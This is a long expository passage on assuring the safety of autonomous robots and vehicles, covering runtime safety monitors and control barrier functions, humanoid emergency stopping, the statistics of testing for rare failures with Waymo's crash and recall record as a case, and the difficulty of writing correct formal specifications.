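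Sifakis and Harel stress that the monitor must detect trouble while the backup controller can still deal with it. If a robot is moving at 10 metres per second and the monitor waits until the free distance falls below 10 metres, the backup can no longer prevent the collision. Switching too early is safe but wasteful, because the slower, simpler backup does work that the better controller could have done. There is no general rule for when to switch, so engineers have to design the switch for each machine.

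Desai, Qadeer and Seshia, in *Programming Safe Robotics Systems*, demonstrated the idea with a drone that had to visit four points repeatedly among obstacles. The manufacturer's own flight software was tuned for speed. It worked for most of the mission, but in fast manoeuvres it sometimes overshot and took the drone into obstacles. The researchers added a monitor that predicted when the drone was about to leave a safe corridor around its planned path. A recovery program then steered the drone back towards the middle and returned control to the original software. In one run the recovery program took over several times, and the drone completed its mission. (Sifakis and Harel distinguish their scheme from Simplex because theirs returns control in this way, whereas in their account a Simplex system shuts down. Other researchers use the name for both.)

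In *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026) describe a more recent experiment with a wheeled robot of a kind that might deliver parcels. They gave the monitor several verified backup controllers, because each can recover from situations that the others can't. Before the robot ran, they calculated the situations from which each backup was certain to recover, which left the monitor little to compute. They tested the design with equations, then in a detailed physical simulator, and finally on the robot, where the main controller was a neural network trained to imitate examples. The system stayed safe when they introduced faults. The monitor took 0.028 milliseconds on average to decide and 4.13 milliseconds at worst, less than a tenth of each control cycle.

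This shows that a monitor can be fast enough for a small robot. But "safe" in this experiment meant staying close to a planned path and pointing roughly along it. Both conditions are much easier to define and measure than the safety of everyone nearby.

### A limit on every action

A Simplex monitor leaves the planner alone until the last safe moment and then takes all control away from it. A control barrier function works more gradually, by turning a set of safe conditions into a limit on each command. For the yard vehicle and a stationary obstacle, a suitable function is

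h = distance − v²/2b

This is the room the vehicle would have left over if it braked fully now. The vehicle is safe as long as h isn't negative. The rule for keeping it that way is

dh/dt ≥ −αh

where dh/dt is the rate at which h changes and α is a positive number that engineers choose. The spare room may shrink, but it has to shrink more slowly as less of it remains.

Suppose the vehicle is 15 metres from a parked truck and moving at 10 metres per second, b is 5 metres per second squared, and α is 1 per second. The braking distance is 10 metres, so h is 5 metres and may shrink by at most 5 metres per second. The distance to the truck shrinks at 10 metres per second. If the vehicle brakes at u, its braking distance shrinks too, at a rate of vu/b, which here is 2u. The rule therefore becomes

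−10 + 2u ≥ −5

and the vehicle must brake at 2.5 metres per second squared or more. If the planner has chosen to brake at 1, a safety filter raises this to 2.5. If the planner has chosen 3, the filter changes nothing. In general, the filter picks the permitted command closest to the one the planner wanted.

At the same speed but 20 metres away, the vehicle may hold its speed but not accelerate. At 12 metres it must brake at 4 metres per second squared, and at 10 metres it must brake at the full 5. The rule never requires more than the brakes can deliver, because the requirement reaches b only when h reaches zero. The filter starts to act much further away than the Simplex monitor but is gentler, which matters for a vehicle that carries containers. Engineers can adjust this with α. If α is 2, the vehicle doesn't have to brake at 15 metres.

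If the obstacle is a worker walking towards the vehicle at 1.6 metres per second, the required braking at 15 metres rises from 2.5 to 3.3 metres per second squared. At 10 metres it rises to 5.8, which is more than the brakes can deliver, so no permitted command is left and the guarantee fails. Engineers would have to change h to allow for walking people from the start. Jäger and colleagues list this kind of failure among the drawbacks of barrier functions, and describe finding a valid function for a complicated machine with limited motors as an open problem. Filters can also switch on and off rapidly near the boundary, which makes the robot jerk and wears out its motors.

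The rule also assumes continuous correction, but a computer sends a command and holds it until the next update. The filter in *Can I join you?* (2026), a paper on groups of humanoids, works this way. Between updates, it also treats a robot under human control as stationary. The paper therefore calls the filter a safety intervention, not a guarantee that the robots won't collide.

*Safety-Critical Whole-Body Control for Humanoid Robots via Input-to-State Safe Control Barrier Functions* (2026) describes tests of a safety filter on a physical humanoid. A user repeatedly commanded the robot's right hand towards an obstacle. One setting controlled how much margin the filter kept for errors in the model of the robot. With a suitable setting, the filter diverted the hand each time, and there was no collision in the original attempt or in three repeats. In three trials without a suitable setting,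 the hand crossed the boundary every time, and its modelled shape overlapped the obstacle's by up to 8 centimetres. The researchers concluded that the filter is effective if engineers choose the setting well. They could find a good setting by trial because a hand that goes 8 centimetres too far in a laboratory does little harm, but engineers have less opportunity to do this with a 50-tonne vehicle.

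### When the monitor has the wrong information

The calculation for the yard vehicle assumes that the measured distance to the obstacle is correct. Suppose a mechanic is crouching 15 metres ahead, and the neural network that processes the camera images misses him and reports 60 metres of free road. The monitor, working exactly as its designers proved it would, calculates 50 metres of spare room and lets the vehicle accelerate.

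Many experiments avoid this problem by giving the filter better information than a working robot would have. *Humanoid robots for safety-critical electrical switching* (2026) compares several of them. In one, an Apple Vision Pro headset located the obstacles for the filter, instead of sensors on the robot. Another treated the shape of the surroundings as known and left perception to later work. The paper's own study used a camera on the robot, but a person controlled the robot remotely and selected the object it was allowed to touch. These are reasonable ways to study a filter, but they provide little evidence of how well it would protect someone the robot had failed to detect.

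One remedy is to give the monitor its own source of information. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) explains that duplicating a program doesn't protect well against design faults, because both copies tend to make the same mistake. Different sensors or methods share fewer weaknesses, so the paper applies the Simplex idea to perception as well as control. The yard vehicle's monitor could use a laser scanner and treat any solid object in the lane as a person, so it would only need to detect a crouching mechanic, not recognise one. But the vehicle would then stop for every loose tarpaulin, and thick fog might still cause both the cameras and the scanner to fail.

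Even a monitor with perfect information guards only against dangers that its designers have expressed as a rule. In the accident with the impatient truck driver, the braking filter would have correctly stopped the yard vehicle, but that stop led the driver to pull out. Designers who use a monitor don't have to list every cause of a collision, but they still have to specify the kinds of harm it should prevent.

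### Robots that cannot simply stop

Halting is sometimes unsafe, as Levitt warns, and this is a serious problem for this approach because a monitor must have a safe action to switch to. The yard vehicle can usually brake, but a humanoid can stand still safely only while its motors, sensors and software keep working.

In *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (2026), Ding, Cui and two other Siemens engineers put a Unitree G1, a commercial humanoid, in a work cell of 3 by 1.5 metres and gave it a conventional safety system. If someone crossed a light beam or pressed the emergency button, a safety-rated computer sent the robot a wireless command to stop. Engineers can calculate the reliability of this part of the system with established methods. In a comparable conventional system, the last step is a pair of switches that cut the power, with about 1.5 dangerous failures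 per billion hours. The humanoid instead relies on its balancing software for the last step, and that software has no known failure rate.

The engineers then interrupted the robot's communications while it was moving. They tried four ways of doing this, such as switching off the wireless access point, three times each. The robot came to a balanced standstill within 0.5 to 1.3 seconds in all 12 trials. This is encouraging, but if one stop in ten ended in a fall, 12 successes in a row would still happen more than a quarter of the time. Stopping faster isn't always safer, because a sudden halt can make the robot lose its balance. If it has one foot in the air, it usually has to finish the step first. Ding and colleagues put the total response time at about 1.1 seconds in the worst case. A person walking at 1.6 metres per second covers almost 1.8 metres in that time, more than the width of the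 cell.

Other machines have versions of this problem. A drone has to keep flying until it can land, so its monitor must act well before the battery runs out. Fisher, Ferrando and Cardoso point out that a monitor that reads only the present charge may warn too late for the drone to get home, so it should predict the remaining flight time. A car in the fast lane of a motorway may be in more danger after it stops than before, so its safe state is at the roadside. If pulling over takes 15 seconds at 30 metres per second, the backup has to work for 450 metres, among drivers whose behaviour nobody can prove anything about. It must also change lanes well, so it can't be nearly as simple as a program that only brakes.

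Sun, Pan and colleagues (2026) offer a partial answer in *Learning Safe-Stoppability Monitors for Humanoid Robots*. They trained a neural network to predict whether a humanoid could still stop safely from its current position and movement. For training examples, they ran the robot's emergency program in a simulator, starting from states recorded on a real robot, and noted whether the robot ended up standing without a fall or collision. Failures were rare, so they ran more simulations from states where the network's predictions were least reliable. On a working robot, the monitor starts the emergency program as soon as the predicted chance of success falls below a chosen threshold, while a safe stop is still likely. They also deployed the monitor on a real G1 humanoid.

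The method addresses the right question, but it loses much of Simplex's appeal because the monitor is also a learned program. The method also applies only to a known task in known surroundings. Ding and colleagues, three of whom also worked on this study, think such a monitor could reduce the risk but can't by itself achieve the failure rate that certification requires.

Engineers can also prepare several levels of response instead of a single emergency stop. The yard vehicle might slow to walking pace when its cameras and scanner disagree, pull into a marked bay if the disagreement lasts, and brake fully only when something is close. It could ask the control room for help once it had stopped in the bay, but not while it was moving, because an answer might come too late. Engineers need separate evidence that each level works. Feng and colleagues suggest deliberately introducing a fault and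 measuring how often, and how quickly, the robot's fallback succeeds.

Where no fallback is good enough, tighter limits may be the only option. A factory can keep people out of a humanoid's reach, as the cage around a welding arm does, so that a fall damages only the robot and its load. This works, but the more an owner relies on limits for safety, the less use the owner gets from the robot's autonomy. That trade-off is sensible in a port or a factory, but much less so in the care home, where the robot must be close to frail people to be useful.

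### Joining the three approaches

Researchers have begun to plan how to combine runtime assurance with testing and proof. *Making Embodied AI Reliable* (Zheng, Weerakoon and colleagues, 2026) sets out an agenda based on discussions at AAAI 2026, an artificial intelligence conference. It traces the unreliability of embodied AI, which is AI that acts through a physical machine, to imperfect perception, unpredictable people, changing surroundings and unexpected interactions between a robot's own components.

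For testing, they want language models to turn written requirements into scenarios, with explicit rules to remove impossible ones, such as a container floating above the quay. They would measure coverage by the objects, movements and conditions in the scenarios, because measures based on activity inside a neural network have shown little connection with finding defects.

One proposal is to look for a level of description for proofs between "do not harm humans", which is too vague to formalise, and individual pixels, which carry too little meaning. A description such as "a person is beside the container, four metres ahead" might suit both people and verification software. Engineers could then verify each component separately, on stated assumptions about the others, instead of attempting one proof for the whole robot. Monitors would check those assumptions while the robot runs. If an assumption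 failed, the robot could reduce its autonomy, keep to a smaller area, ask a person for help or switch to a more cautious controller.

Engineers are meant to use each of the three parts to correct the others. Suppose the port's monitors record that vehicles need longer to stop just after they leave the washing bay. Engineers could add wet brakes to the simulated scenarios, lower the braking force assumed in the proof, and set a speed limit near the bay until they had a better solution. Approval would continue after certification, because engineers would keep revising the tests, the proof and the limits as they gathered evidence from use.

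*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) sets out a second agenda, from a seminar in the Shonan series. It uses the Simplex architecture as the layer that protects the running machine. Large AI models would help to interpret scenes and write specifications, but would not control the machine directly. Perception software that labels something a "pedestrian" would also have to report the evidence for that label, how uncertain the label is, and the conditions in which it is reliable. When those conditions didn't hold, the software would report "unknown". A monitor could then respond to uncertainty before it led to an error, but it would still miss cases where a network is confidently wrong.

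Neither agenda reports a trial of the complete scheme on a robot. The AAAI group acknowledges that current methods of testing, proof and monitoring often use incompatible descriptions of the world, so a fault found with one may have no counterpart in another. The cycle of correction also depends on what the monitors record. A vehicle's log would include a long stopping distance near the washing bay, but might contain nothing unusual if the vehicle came up silently behind a worker and startled him into the path of a truck.

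## Can testing and experience show that a robot is safe enough?

All three approaches depend on tests or records of use, if only to measure a braking force or check that a sensor detects people. How much this evidence can establish depends partly on arithmetic.

### A clean record of n hours

Suppose a robot causes serious injuries at a constant rate of λ per hour, and what happens in one hour doesn't affect the next. If each hour is divided into k short moments, each with an injury probability of λ/k, the probability of n hours without an injury is (1 − λ/k)ⁿᵏ, which approaches e^(−λn) as k grows.

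A tester who has seen no injuries in n hours can rule out any rate that would have made such a clean record very unlikely. By convention, that means a probability below 5 per cent, so the highest rate the tester can't rule out satisfies

e^(−λn) = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives λn = ln 20, or about 3.0, and therefore

λ ≈ 3/n

If a test of length n ends without an injury, the statistical rule of three gives 95 per cent confidence that the injury rate is no higher than 3/n. If the true rate were higher, fewer than one such test in twenty would end without an injury. The probability that the robot is safe also depends on what was known before the test, so it isn't necessarily 95 per cent.

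If a society tolerates one serious injury per 10 million hours, as in the earlier example, a maker needs 30 million hours without a serious injury to support that figure. A fleet of 1,000 yard vehicles running day and night would take about 3.4 years to log those hours, and the port's twenty vehicles would take about 171 years.

Machines that are safe enough can also fail the test. A vehicle that exactly meets the target has only a 5 per cent chance of completing 30 million hours without an injury, and one that is ten times safer still fails about a quarter of the time. After one injury, the requirement rises to about 47 million hours.

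The rule assumes that somebody notices every injury. It also assumes that the tested vehicles run the same software in the same conditions as the vehicles in use, so strictly the count restarts with every software update.

### Butler and Finelli on life-critical software

Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), did similar arithmetic at NASA for software such as flight controls. In their main example, the software is allowed a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight, or one failure per 10 billion hours on average. The first failure would take about 114,000 years to appear with ten copies on test, and 114 years with 10,000 copies. They assumed that every input has the same probability of causing a failure and that the tests reproduce real operating conditions. They noted that the problem gets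 harder if the probability varies over time.

Testers usually fix the bugs they find, so the software should improve as they go. Butler and Finelli looked at an earlier experiment that tracked six programs through such repairs. One program's probability of failing on a given input fell from 98 per cent after the first repair to 0.08 per cent after the sixth. If that trend continued, programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to meet the requirement, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years.

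They also considered having separate teams write several versions of a program and letting the versions vote. If three versions each fail once in a million runs, independently, then two fail together only about three times in a trillion. But in an experiment by Knight and Leveson, 27 versions of one program ran on a million inputs and failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Mild dependence is almost impossible to detect. Suppose each version fails once per 100,000 hours, and two fail together once per 10 million hours, a thousand times as often as if they were independent. The two would probably never fail together during a test lasting a hundred years.

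This is also a problem for supporters of proof. Butler and Finelli pointed out that experiments can't show whether proof or voting produces better software at these levels of reliability, because failures are too rare to count with either method. Anyone who prefers proof for such systems has to rely on reasoning or extrapolation.

The port's target is a thousand times less strict than their example, and it is at the edge of the range they called "ultrareliable". Littlewood, in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, likewise concluded that anyone can scientifically justify claims of only "relatively modest" reliability. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, was more hopeful. He argued that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in all, and that those who only follow a standard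 may miss chances to reduce risk.

### Kalra and Paddock on driverless cars

Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to safety*, asked how far driverless cars would have to drive to demonstrate their safety. Human drivers set a high standard. The version published by RAND, the American research organisation where they worked, gives 77 reported injuries and 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles* reports that driverless cars would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95 per cent confidence that they are no more deadly than human drivers. This is the rule of three again, since 3 divided by 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles is about 275 million miles. A hundred cars averaging 25 miles an hour, day and night, would take twelve and a half years to drive that far.

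Injuries are much easier to study because they are more common. The same formula gives only 3.9 million miles for a rate of 77 injuries per 100 million miles. But measuring a death rate is harder than showing that it is below a limit. To know the rate to within 20 per cent, researchers need to observe about 96 deaths, which at the human rate takes 8.8 billion miles.

The paper's model gives every mile the same small chance of a death. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, part of a mailing-list exchange, Ladkin (2025) was disappointed that the paper didn't mention Butler and Finelli. He was replying to Phil Koopman, who called the paper dated and said that researchers had since explored the limits of such calculations at length. The paper's numbers are still correct, but they depend on every mile carrying the same risk.

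### What Waymo has driven since

By the end of June 2026, Waymo, a driverless taxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel, almost exactly the distance Kalra and Paddock calculated. According to Waymo's own analysis, its cars had 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, against 3.77 for human drivers, a reduction of 82 per cent. That amounts to about 180 injury crashes, compared with about 1,020 for human drivers over the same distance. Waymo's cars had about 3 crashes that caused a serious injury or a death, compared with about 58 for human drivers, a reduction of 95 per cent.

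The company made the comparison itself, but it used crash reports that the law requires it to file. It publishes the data so others can repeat the work, and peer-reviewed journals have published papers on the method. The analysis counts every crash, regardless of fault, and covers parts of Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta.

The comparison group is everyone who drives a passenger vehicle on similar streets in those areas, including drunk, tired and distracted drivers. Waymo adjusts for the parts of each city where its cars drive most, but not for the time of day. A careful, sober driver would be a tougher standard, but nobody records how many miles such people drive. Having newer cars seems to explain little of Waymo's better record. In a study of insurance claims over 25 million miles, Waymo had 92 per cent fewer injury claims than drivers overall and 90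 per cent fewer than drivers of recent models.

The reduction varies a lot by type of crash:

| Injury crashes | Expected with human drivers | Waymo |
|---|---|---|
| With another vehicle at an intersection | 404 | 15 |
| With a pedestrian | 93 | 7 |
| With a cyclist | 65 | 9 |
| With no other vehicle or person | 72 | 2 |
| Front of one vehicle into rear of another | 169 | 88 |

Almost half of Waymo's injury crashes are front-to-rear. The count covers crashes regardless of fault, including those in which a human driver ran into the back of a Waymo.

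Recalculating Waymo's 95 per cent confidence intervals from its counts, and treating the human rate as exact, gives a reduction of 79 to 85 per cent for all injury crashes and 85 to 99 per cent for serious ones. These ranges allow for chance but not for errors in the human rate. For all injury crashes, Waymo raises that rate on the assumption that police never hear of 32 per cent of them. Without that correction, the 82 per cent reduction would fall to about 74 per cent. The comparison for serious injuries has no such correction, and the reduction there is even larger. A reasonable adjustment therefore seems unlikely to make the benefit disappear.

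At the national rate, people would cause about three deaths in 271 million miles, so even a record of no deaths would barely show that Waymo's cars were no worse than average. Waymo agrees that it has too few miles to compare deaths separately, and it includes them among the serious crashes. As other evidence, it offers simulations of fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona. Its software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the crash, and 82 per cent when it replaced the other driver.

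Waymo's record wouldn't meet the port's target either. If the cars averaged 15 miles an hour, which is only a guess, they drove for about 18 million hours. They had three serious crashes in that time, so a tester couldn't rule out a rate as high as about one per 2.3 million hours. Waymo says these statistics aren't meant to establish whether its cars are safe enough. It makes that judgment through a safety case before each release.

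### The closed lanes

The analysis leaves out freeways, where Waymo had driven too few miles to compare. In April 2026, six Waymo cars on freeways in Phoenix drove past signs for closed ramps into planned construction zones. On 18 May, seven on freeways in the Bay Area drove between cones into lanes where construction was under way. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which Waymo filed with the US road-safety regulator, attributes the defect to software that sometimes failed to recognise a construction zone and sometimes gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards.

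Waymo restricted freeway driving, recalled 3,871 vehicles and began installing new software on 16 June. The new version was supposed to recognise construction zones better, give them more weight and slow down near them. Freeway rides resumed on 25 June.

It didn't solve the problem. The cars had eight closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). On 5 November, three cars entered an active closure on US Route 101. The next day, a car tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic, and an officer swerved in front of it to slow it down (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*).

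California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from the state's freeways starting 11 November. A department spokesperson told KQED (*‘Hazard to Public Safety’*) that the cars were an "imminent hazard" because they kept entering places where people were working, even after corrective action in the spring. Waymo then stopped freeway rides nationwide for the second time that year, but kept carrying passengers on city streets.

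Waymo also filed two recalls, each covering all 4,488 of its vehicles. One dealt with police officers and others directing traffic by hand, and followed a collision in which a car had obeyed an officer who was then briefly hidden from view. Waymo had already finished that update on 6 November. The other recall dealt with closed freeway lanes. At the end of November, Waymo still had no final fix and was keeping its cars off freeways. California hasn't said when it might lift its ban.

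Waymo reported no collisions or injuries in the eleven closed-lane incidents, but that can't show that the next one would be harmless. Even if nearly one in four such incidents injured someone, there would be a 5 per cent chance of eleven in a row without an injury.

Conventional practice partly worked here. The company reported near misses, and a regulator took the cars off the freeways before any of them hit a worker. The repair was less successful, and an earlier one is also in doubt. Waymo had recalled its cars in December 2025 because some that had stopped for a school bus drove on while its red lights were still flashing, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that NHTSA is now investigating whether the update from that recall failed, since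 most of the violations came after it.

This is consistent with the 82 per cent figure, because a fleet can have far fewer crashes than people do and still make a mistake that almost no human driver would make repeatedly. An average over all crashes reveals little about a particular mistake until that mistake causes a noticeable share of them.

### What carries over

Waymo pools the miles from all its software versions because each version drives too few on its own. If its cars drive 5 million miles a week and it releases a major version every six weeks, each version drives 30 million miles. Human drivers would have about six serious crashes in that distance, so a version with none is probably less than half as dangerous as they are. This check is useful, but it comes only after the version has carried passengers. To make even the simplest claim about deaths, the company would have to keep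 one version in service for more than a year. For anything rarer, it has to assume that the new version is no worse than the old one in the ways that matter, which can't be established from the driving record.

Waymo's record is surprisingly good evidence of how safe its cars would be in a new city. The human rate of injury crashes on comparable streets ranges from 1.95 per million miles in Phoenix to 6.71 in San Francisco, but Waymo's stays between 0.52 and 0.86 in all five areas. Waymo could reasonably predict a rate in that range for another warm American city. The prediction would not extend to snow, which these areas hardly get, or to heavy flooding. In May 2026 Waymo reported, in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), that on faster roads its cars might slow down for a flooded lane without stopping.

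The closed-lane incidents also show a weakness in counting miles. The rule of three treats each vehicle-hour as an independent trial, but cars with the same software tend to make the same mistake when they meet the same cones. Five cars entered construction zones in Phoenix on the same day in April, and seven did so in the Bay Area on one day in May. A thousand yard vehicles in a single port would log 30 million hours in 3.4 years, but they would go through only three or four winters and perhaps one serious flood. For hazards that depend on winter weather or flooding, the effective sample size is the number of winters or floods, however many vehicles the port runs.

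This matters most for disasters. The port's worst accident might be the vehicle dragging a burning fuel container towards a crowded quay. Suppose a flaw in the vehicle would cause this once in a billion hours of operation. Even with the flaw, the vehicle would almost certainly run for thirty million hours without this accident, so such a record would be little evidence that the flaw is absent. A good record with ordinary injuries is also only weak evidence, since the two kinds of accident may have nothing in common. Investigating one accident can sometimes reveal more than the accident rate does, as with the Cruise driverless taxi that dragged a pedestrian in San Francisco in 2023.

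Most robot makers have neither a fleet like Waymo's nor comparable data on human performance. American police record crashes, and states estimate how far people drive, so a company can compare its cars with ordinary drivers. A maker of care-home humanoids would need to know how often human carers scald or drop people per hour of work, and care homes would have to report these accidents consistently. It would also need enough hours of operation. A thousand humanoids that each work 5,000 hours a year would take six years to reach 30 million hours, and their software is unlikely to stay the same for that long.

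### Needing fewer hours

Simulation can speed up testing. Ten thousand computers, each running a simulated yard vehicle at normal speed, would finish 30 million hours in about four months. Butler and Finelli had doubts about faster testing, because a system that takes ten inputs a second must process an enormous number of them, and testers must also work out whether each response was right. A program can judge some responses automatically, such as whether the vehicle hit someone, but it is less good at judging whether the vehicle frightened someone.

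The bigger difficulty is that some injuries come from situations that the simulator gets wrong or leaves out. More simulated hours can make the estimated injury rate for correctly simulated situations as precise as anyone likes, but they can't reduce the rate from the others. If simulated drivers never lose patience behind a stopped vehicle, a billion simulated hours won't include the accident with the impatient truck driver. To show that such omissions cause less than one injury per 10 million hours, engineers need real experience or a convincing argument that they have left out nothing important. Zheng and colleagues warn that scenarios written by language models often need a person to check them.

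Deliberately difficult tests save time by skipping the hours in which nothing happens. Suppose someone steps out in front of the yard vehicle, close enough to be in danger, once per 1,000 hours. Thirty million hours would contain 30,000 of these events. If engineers stage 30,000 of them with a dummy and the vehicle never hits it, the failure rate is below one in 10,000 events by the rule of three, or one per 10 million hours of normal operation. At two minutes each, the tests take 1,000 hours.

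That greatly reduces the testing needed, but the result depends on the figure of once per 1,000 hours. If people actually step out once per 100 hours, the same tests can only support a claimed rate of harm ten times as high. The staged events also have to resemble the real ones in speed, lighting, clothing and whatever else affects the vehicle, and they cover only one way of hurting people. Waymo's reconstructed crashes are similarly limited. They show how its software handles situations that human drivers got into, but they don't cover mistakes that human drivers rarely make, such as driving between cones into a closed lane.

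Evidence from before the test can also reduce the hours. Suppose a proof about the brakes, a good record with an earlier model and a careful review have convinced engineers that a yard vehicle is 90 per cent likely to injure someone only once per 100 million hours. They give a 10 per cent probability to a hidden flaw that would raise this to once per million. A vehicle with the flaw would have about a 5 per cent chance of getting through 3 million hours without an injury, and a vehicle without it would have a 97 per cent chance. After 3 million clean hours, Bayes' rule reduces the probability of the flaw from 10 per cent to about 0.6 per cent:

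(0.1 × 0.05) / (0.1 × 0.05 + 0.9 × 0.97) ≈ 0.006

The engineers have reached high confidence with a tenth of the hours by allowing for only two possibilities. A flaw that injured someone once per 5 million hours would also make the robot miss the target, and it would go undetected in the same test more than half the time. The test result alone is not a good reason to rule out such a flaw.

Proof and testing complement each other in this calculation, although supporters of testing sometimes treat proof as a rival method. A theorem about braking can justify ruling out a whole class of flaws, so that tests only have to address the rest. For rare accidents, proof may be one of the few sources of prior evidence strong enough for a feasible amount of testing to show that the robot is safe enough.

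### What would change people's minds

More miles could show whether driverless cars cause fewer deaths than human drivers on ordinary streets. If they reduce deaths by four-fifths, about as much as they reduce injuries, some 580 million miles would probably be enough to show that their death rate is below the national rate for human drivers. If they only halve deaths, it would take nearly 2 billion. A fleet that drives millions of miles a week can cover these distances in years, whereas Kalra and Paddock's hundred cars would have needed decades. A clear reduction ought to persuade people who think that only proof can justify putting such machines among the public.

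Successful predictions would be more persuasive than a larger total. Before opening in a snowy city or releasing a major version, a company could use its simulations and staged tests to predict the rates of injuries and of less serious errors, such as entering closed lanes, and publish those predictions. If the results kept matching them, sceptics would have to accept that engineers can learn something from testing about conditions they haven't yet met. If a version passed every test and then injured people twice as often as the previous version, those who want to extend existing practice should lose much of their confidence in that practice.

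Waymo's return to freeways will be a small trial of this kind. It had eleven incidents from 1 October to 9 November, or about one every three and a half days. If it drives as many freeway miles a day as before, eleven days without an incident would be reasonable evidence of some improvement, and about 110 days would be evidence of a tenfold improvement. Because the incidents come in clusters, a cautious regulator would wait longer and ask how many closures the cars had met in that time.

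## Can anyone state what the robot must do and what it will meet?

Injury counts and staged tests mean little until somebody has decided what counts as a failure. *Intent Formalization* (2026), a paper on checking AI-written software, notes that even the expected result of a single test is a small specification. If the port's yard vehicle stops two metres from a dummy, a tester needs a rule about distance to mark the run as a pass or a fail. A proof also needs such rules, written in a stricter language, and a description of the robot's surroundings.

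### Two ways a proved robot can do harm

A verification theorem guarantees a requirement ψ only when an assumption φ holds. *A survey of research questions for robust and beneficial AI* points out that a verified robot can therefore still do harm if φ is false in the real world or ψ is the wrong requirement.

The braking proof for the port's faster yard vehicle allows it to accelerate when travelling at 10 metres per second as long as it has 11.41 metres of free distance. The proof assumes that the brakes always deliver at least 5 metres per second squared. If rain on an oily surface halves that to 2.5, stopping from 10 metres per second takes 10²/(2 × 2.5) = 20 metres, and a vehicle that starts to brake 11.41 metres from a parked truck hits it at about 24 kilometres an hour. Rechecking every step of the proof by computer would not reveal the problem, because the steps are still valid and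 only the assumption about the brakes is false.

The port could assume braking of 2.5 metres per second squared in its proof, instead of 5. Its vehicles would then need 21.8 metres on every dry day, and they would still be unsafe on ice. If ice cut the braking to 1, stopping would take 50 metres. Engineers can't find a value low enough for every surface, so they have to decide which surfaces the vehicle will stay off.

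The survey illustrates a wrong requirement with an example from a textbook by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig. A robot vacuum cleaner must clean up as much dirt as possible, and it can empty its own container. The best way to meet the requirement is to repeatedly dump the dirt on the floor and collect it again. A robot that collected the same 100 grams of dust ten times would score a kilogram, but the room would be no cleaner than after the first pass. The requirement should have been about how clean the floor is.

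The survey also mentions a mixed case, in which meeting the requirement does harm only because the assumption is false. For example, the port might require a vehicle to clear the lane after a minor collision, on the assumption that nobody is underneath it. The rule is sensible if the assumption is true, but if someone is under the vehicle, it will hurt them by following the rule.

Verifying the specification as well would not solve these problems, because to prove that ψ leads to good results, engineers would need a formal definition of good results, which would be another specification.

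### Three attempts at one rule

Johann Schumann, a computer scientist at NASA's Ames Research Center, worked on a system that generated aerospace software together with a proof of its safety. In *Johann Schumann on high-assurance systems*, he told Muehlhauser that a small, simple program could check each result, so his group didn't have to trust the complicated programs that wrote the code and found the proof. But they did have to trust the formulas that described the safety policy and the subject matter. In his experience, a formula longer than five lines very probably contains a bug, and there is no easy way to avoid this. He expects the specification of complex software to contain at least as many bugs as the code.

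This is one engineer's experience and not a measurement, but much shorter formulas go wrong too. Suppose an engineer wants to say that the yard vehicle stops for people, and writes:

always (person_in_lane → eventually stopped)

A vehicle that runs someone over and then stops satisfies this rule. The engineer tries again with the port's three-metre margin:

always (person_in_lane → distance ≥ 3)

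Now no vehicle can satisfy the rule, because a person may step into the lane two metres ahead. To make the rule provable, the engineer assumes that nobody will enter the lane less than 11.41 + 3, or about 14.4, metres ahead of the vehicle. This distance is for a vehicle moving at 10 metres per second and a person who stands still after entering the lane. The proof then works, but the assumption is false if a dock worker steps out from behind a container closer than that.

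The engineer has moved the difficulty from the requirement to the assumption, and can reduce it only by changing the vehicle or the port. At 5 metres per second, the same formula requires 3.2 metres instead of 11.41, so a lower speed limit beside the container rows would protect people who step out much closer to the vehicle. The failed attempts were useful if they led the engineer to that limit.

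### Which requirements resist formal statement

Emil Vassev, a software researcher at the University of Limerick, told Muehlhauser in *Emil Vassev on Formal Verification* that engineers can formalise basically any property they can measure, quantify or describe as a function. He said current methods cannot formalise ethics, feelings, cultural differences or human behaviour. He placed two kinds of requirement between these extremes: goals that a system can meet partly or gradually, and guarantees that something good will eventually happen. The second kind seems less of an obstacle than he suggested, since Fisher's group had stated and checked such requirements for a satellite.

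Muehlhauser asked Vassev what engineers could prove about a driverless car to make people more confident that it would never injure a pedestrian. Vassev proposed identifying every critical situation near pedestrians and specifying what the car should do in each. Near a school or children, for example, it would slow to 20 miles an hour. The car can easily measure its speed, but it also needs software to recognise children, and nobody has a formula for what a child looks like. Vassev also suggested that a car with faulty brakes should turn off its engine near pedestrians. But a car without brakes keeps rolling after its engine stops, and an electric car would lose whatever braking its motor could still provide. These were quick illustrations in an interview, so it would be unfair to treat them as a design, but a computer could prove that a car obeyed the brake rule perfectly even though the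 rule might not stop the car in time.

Schumann illustrated the trouble with human behaviour using TCAS, the system that warns airline pilots of an imminent mid-air collision and tells them how to avoid it. Researchers had studied TCAS in detail and written formal specifications of it, but two aircraft still collided over Überlingen in Germany in 2002, after pilots received conflicting instructions from TCAS and an understaffed air traffic control centre. Schumann described accurate modelling of people who share control with a machine as a big unsolved issue.

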